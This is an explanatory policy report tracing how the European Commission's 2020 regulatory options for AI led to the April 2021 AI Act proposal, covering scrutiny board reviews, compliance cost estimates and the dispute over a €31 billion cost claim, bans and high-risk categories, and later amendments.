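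The European Parliament was more definite about legislation. On 20 October it adopted resolutions on AI ethics, liability and copyright. In the ethics resolution, it recommended that the Commission propose a law to help Europe benefit from AI and to protect ethical principles.

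## How did the July options become the April 2021 proposal?

DG CNECT, the Commission department in charge, sent a draft of the full impact assessment to the Regulatory Scrutiny Board on 18 November 2020, about ten weeks after comments on the July document closed. The Board met on 16 December and gave a negative opinion. DG CNECT submitted a new version on 23 February 2021, the Board approved it, and the Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April.

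### Two opinions from the Regulatory Scrutiny Board

The European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021) contains both opinions. In the first, the Board complained that the draft dealt mainly with the legal form of the options and too little with their content. The content matters because "a regulation on high-risk AI" could cover ten uses or a thousand. The Board also found the set incomplete and asked why DG CNECT had discarded some options.

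The Commission wanted to regulate AI partly because AI systems are complex, unpredictable and prone to change, so the Board asked how anyone could reliably identify the high-risk ones. It also asked how a changing list of high-risk products could give companies legal certainty, and on what basis the draft had picked four practices to ban. The Board could not tell how large the costs were for the systems the law would cover, or whether those costs would keep small firms out of the market. It wanted the report to make better use of the consultation, including the views of small firms and of minorities among the respondents.

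On its second review, the Board noted "significant improvements" and let DG CNECT proceed. Another rejection would have put the plan in doubt. The Board still could not see where the cost figures came from, and it told DG CNECT to explain where and why they differed from those in the Commission-funded study by Renda and colleagues.

The final impact assessment addresses much of the first opinion. For each option, the Commission set out the definition of AI, the requirements, how they would be enforced and which authorities would be in charge. It also added a table of the variants it had rejected.

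### How the two lists match

The Commission did not list the July options in the main text of the final impact assessment. The matches in the table below are therefore an interpretation of the two sets of texts, and the Commission might have matched some options differently.

| July option | Closest match in April 2021 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0: baseline | Baseline | Rejected |
| 1: soft law | Part of the baseline | Rejected |
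| 2: voluntary label | April Option 1 | Rejected |
| 3a: remote biometric identification | Fits within April Option 2, separate laws for particular sectors and uses | Rejected as a separate approach, but its rules went into April Options 3, 3+ and 4 |
| 3b: high-risk AI | April Option 3 | Chosen as part of April Option 3+ |
| 3c: all AI | April Option 4 | Rejected |
| 4: combination | April Option 3+, rules for high-risk AI plus voluntary codes of conduct for the rest | Chosen |

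The loosest match is between July Option 3a and April Option 2, which was much broader. The April option could have included changes to the laws on toys, lifts, cars and medical devices, as well as new laws on recruitment software or deep fakes (realistic fake images, video or sound).

Soft law was no longer a separate option. The European Commission assumed that the EU would promote voluntary codes even without a new law, so it counted them as part of the baseline. This is reasonable for the expert group's guidelines and questionnaire, which already existed. But the baseline also included possible future steps, such as encouraging companies to agree on a single set of principles and to report on their own compliance. Because the Commission compared every option with this baseline, it never measured how much those steps could achieve by themselves. Keidanren and the banks, which had preferred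 soft law, had some reason to feel that it had not been fairly assessed.

The Commission expected that under the baseline the risks would remain and member states would pass their own laws. It also doubted the optimistic market forecasts. In March 2020 one forecaster predicted that sales of facial recognition would grow by 14.5% a year. In June, after complaints about discrimination, IBM stopped developing and selling such systems, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to the police. These decisions support the Commission's view that mistrust can shrink a market, although no law forced the companies to make them.

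### Why April Option 3+ won

The Commission compared the options on four objectives and on cost, proportionality and fit with other EU policies. The first four rows of the table compare each option with the baseline.

| | April 1: label | April 2: sectoral laws | April 3: high-risk AI | April 3+: high-risk AI and codes | April 4: all AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and rights | No better | Partly better | Better | Better | Much better |
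| Legal certainty | No better | Partly better | Better | Better | Better |
| Enforcement | No better | Partly better | Better | Better | Much better |
| Single market | Partly better | Partly better | Better | Much better | Better |
| Cost-effective | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Proportionate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

April Option 4 did best on safety and enforcement but worse on cost and proportionality. The Commission thought that most of the additional systems it would cover, such as industrial software, did not depend on public trust and would gain little from the rules. The expense might stop companies from developing harmless and useful AI, including tools that detect bias.

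vzbv and ANEC had supported July Option 3c on the understanding that duties would rise with the risk, but April Option 4 applied the same requirements to every system. Under the April version, the maker of the factory energy optimiser would face the same tests and paperwork as the maker of the CV-screening tool. It was easy to show that this was disproportionate, but doing so did little to assess the graduated law that the consumer groups wanted.

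In the White Paper consultation, 42.5% of respondents wanted to limit new requirements to high-risk AI, and 30.6% had doubts about doing so. According to the European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021), industry and public authorities agreed with the limit, while citizens and civil society were more likely to disagree.

Under April Option 2, legislators could tailor each law to a particular use of AI, such as recruitment software, and the Commission accepted that such laws would probably protect people better in the cases they covered. The EU already had special rules for drones and for trading algorithms. But each law might define AI differently, and a company whose product fell under several laws would have to reconcile them. Legislators might also act only after a problem had become obvious. The Commission could not estimate the costs of this option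 because they would depend on laws that nobody had drafted.

April Options 3 and 3+ differ little. The codes of conduct added in Option 3+ improved the rating only for the single market, because the Commission expected them to increase trust in AI that is not high-risk. The Commission admitted that it did not know how many companies would follow the codes, and it had rated the voluntary label lower because of the same uncertainty. Low uptake would matter less for the codes, since binding rules would already cover the most dangerous systems.

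### What happened to the label

The Commission rejected the label twice, first as an alternative to binding rules and then as an addition to them.

In April 2021, the label became Option 1 and was open to AI of any risk level. A provider that joined would have to meet the five requirements from the White Paper, and authorities could fine a provider that broke its promises or suspend its label. An employer or station operator using the product would have no duties. The main weakness was that the makers of the riskiest systems could choose not to join.

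The White Paper had instead combined a label for lower-risk AI with binding rules for the rest, which avoids that problem. The Commission dropped this version too, reasoning that small firms might find the scheme too complex and expensive, and that standards for so many different products would take a long time to write. It also reasoned that buyers might confuse the label with the CE mark that high-risk systems would carry, as MedTech Europe had warned. A "trustworthy AI" label on a video game could look like a higher distinction than the CE mark on a medical device, although the device would have passed stricter checks.

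The Commission also mentioned "mixed reactions" to the label in the White Paper consultation. A label for lower-risk AI was useful or very useful according to 50.5% of respondents, while 34% disagreed with the idea. The Council had asked for a label and the Parliament had envisaged one. The position papers were more critical. Out of 408, Renda and colleagues counted at least 21 that were sceptical of the label and eight that were explicitly in favour. Public opinion was therefore a weaker reason to drop the label than the practical problems were.

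The codes of conduct preserved part of the idea. Industry associations would write them, and the Commission would neither approve nor enforce them. A company could advertise that it followed a code once it had assessed its own product, and a false claim would count as an unfair commercial practice. The maker of the energy optimiser could still use good conduct as a selling point, but its customers would have to judge for themselves how strict the code was.

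### What the rules would cost

The Commission took its estimates of compliance costs from Renda and colleagues, who listed the tasks each requirement involves, estimated the hours and multiplied them by a standard wage. They assumed that an average AI system costs €170,000 to develop. The Commission then calculated a total for 2025.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the provider per system | €2,763 for data + €4,390 for documentation + €3,627 for information | About €10,800 |
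| Additional cost after normal good practice | About two-thirds of that | €6,000–7,000 |
| Share of development cost | €6,000–7,000 out of €170,000 | "Roughly 4-5%" |
| Cost if the rules covered all AI | 4–5% of €65 billion of investment | About €3 billion |
| Cost for high-risk AI only | 5–15% of €3 billion | €150–450 million, which the Commission widened to €100–500 million |

Some of these steps err on the high side. €7,000 is just over 4% of €170,000, and €65 billion was the top of a range that began at €30 billion. The last step, the share of AI systems that would be high-risk, is the least certain. The Commission assumed 5–15% because the rules were meant for exceptional cases, but legislators had not yet agreed on the list of high-risk systems. Each additional ten percentage points in that share would add about €300 million.

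The total also leaves out human oversight, which the Commission estimated at €5,000–8,000 a year for each user that needs it. This could be the largest cost. If 200 employers use the CV tool and each spends €5,000 a year checking its decisions, together they spend €1 million a year, while the provider's additional cost is about €7,000. Some of these employers would check the results anyway, so the law would not cause all of that spending.

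The Commission added around €100 million for checks by outside bodies, based on €3,000–7,500 per product. Renda and colleagues had estimated €16,800–23,000 for certifying one product. The Board's request for an explanation is understandable given this difference.

Relative to their size, small firms would face the highest costs. A company with fewer than ten employees produces on average €69,000 of value added a year, so €7,000 for one system is about a tenth of that. The Commission planned cheaper conformity assessments and free advice for small firms, but conceded that these would not fully offset the costs.

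The Commission gave no comparable figure for the benefits. In the draft that the Board approved, it said that safer AI and better protection of rights were impossible to quantify. Readers can therefore use the estimates to compare the options' costs, but not to show that the benefits of April Option 3+ exceed its costs.

### The €31 billion claim

Three months after the proposal, *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021) estimated that the act would cost €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. Mueller wrote it for the Center for Data Innovation, part of a think tank that Tech Monitor describes as pro-industry.

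CEPS, the research institute that led the study for the Commission, replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). It suspected that Mueller had taken the study's maximum cost, 17% of development spending, and applied it to all AI investment. The higher forecast in the Commission's impact assessment is €182 billion of AI investment in the EU from 2021 to 2025, and 17% of that is €30.9 billion, which is consistent with Mueller's estimate.

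CEPS objected first that the main requirements would apply only to high-risk systems, which the study assumed to be 10% of the total. That alone reduces €31 billion to about €3.1 billion. Its second objection was that the 17% figure applies only if companies would do nothing to meet the requirements without a law, not even check that their product is accurate. The study expected existing practice and experience to lower costs by around 36% by 2025, and applying this reduction to all five years leaves about €2 billion. This is still more than the Commission's total, mainly because it covers five years rather than one and includes human oversight.

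Mueller's claim about small firms was better supported. Mueller's press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, warned that deploying a high-risk system could cost a small or medium-sized firm up to €400,000. CEPS traced the figure to the cost of a quality management system, a set of internal procedures for controlling how a company designs and tests its products. The study estimated that a new one costs €193,000–330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain. CEPS pointed out that a company pays the full price only if it doesn't already have such a system, and that it can reuse the system for later products.

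According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission officials thought it would be "misleading" to include this cost, since most companies that make AI already have a quality management system. That is plausible for a medical device manufacturer, but less so for a five-person start-up with a CV tool. The €31 billion figure is a large exaggeration, but the Commission's average of €6,000–7,000 could be far too low for some of the smallest providers.

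### What the proposal added

The April proposal contained four bans:

- AI that manipulates people subliminally in ways likely to harm them;
- AI that exploits the vulnerabilities of groups such as children, again with likely harm;
- social scoring by public authorities, which rates people's trustworthiness from their behaviour and penalises them in unrelated areas of life;
- live remote biometric identification by the police in public places, with exceptions such as an imminent terrorist threat.

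The Commission had considered a complete ban on remote biometric identification in public places, which 28% of respondents to the White Paper consultation supported, but it wanted to keep the technology available for serious security threats. More than 60 non-governmental organisations had also asked for bans in areas such as predictive policing and border control. The Commission preferred to regulate AI in these areas, arguing that it could be beneficial with proper safeguards.

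The Commission dropped the White Paper's list of high-risk sectors because it no longer found the list helpful for identifying dangerous uses of AI. The proposal identified high-risk systems in two other ways. Under the first, AI used as a safety component of a product would be high-risk if an outside body already had to check that product. The factory's ventilation software could therefore qualify whether or not manufacturing was considered a high-risk sector.

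Other systems would be high-risk if they were used for a purpose listed in the law, such as recruitment or assessing whether someone can repay a loan. To draw up the list, the Commission began with 132 examples of AI from an international standards report and added others. It assessed each use by how severe the harm could be, how many people it could affect, whether they could avoid the system and whether the result was reversible. The proposal would let the Commission amend the list later within set limits. The Commission also considered letting each provider judge its own system against general criteria, which might have caught uses missing from the list. It rejected this because companies would have had to pay to find out whether the law applied to them.

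The loan example also addresses AFME's complaint about sectors, since a bank and an online shop that used AI to assess a customer's credit would face the same rules. AFME was less likely to welcome lending being on the list at all.

Most providers of listed systems would carry out the conformity assessment themselves and register their systems in a public EU database. Remote biometric identification would need an outside check unless the provider followed recognised standards. To address the problem of "static" product law that it had raised in July, the Commission proposed that providers of AI that keeps learning could describe the expected changes in advance and have them covered by the first assessment. Any other substantial change would require a new assessment.

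Three duties to inform people would apply whatever the level of risk. Companies would have to tell people when they were talking to a chatbot, unless this was obvious. Anyone using AI to recognise emotions, or to sort people into categories such as age or sex by their bodily features, would have to inform the people exposed to it. Users would have to label deep fakes. The last two duties had exceptions. The proposal also provided for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new AI under an authority's supervision before putting it on the market. The companies would get advice but no exemption from the law. The Commission cited a study of a financial sandbox whose firms raised 15% more capital on average in the two years after joining. However, authorities choose who may join a sandbox, so some of these firms might have attracted investors anyway.

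The Parliament and the Council kept this basic structure in the AI Act of 2024 and added rules for general-purpose AI models. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has been in force since 27 July 2026. It postpones the high-risk rules for stand-alone systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to the trade association Leaseurope. The amending law also bans AI that generates sexual deepfakes without consent, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Civil society groups complained that the Commission had proposed the changes without a full impact assessment.
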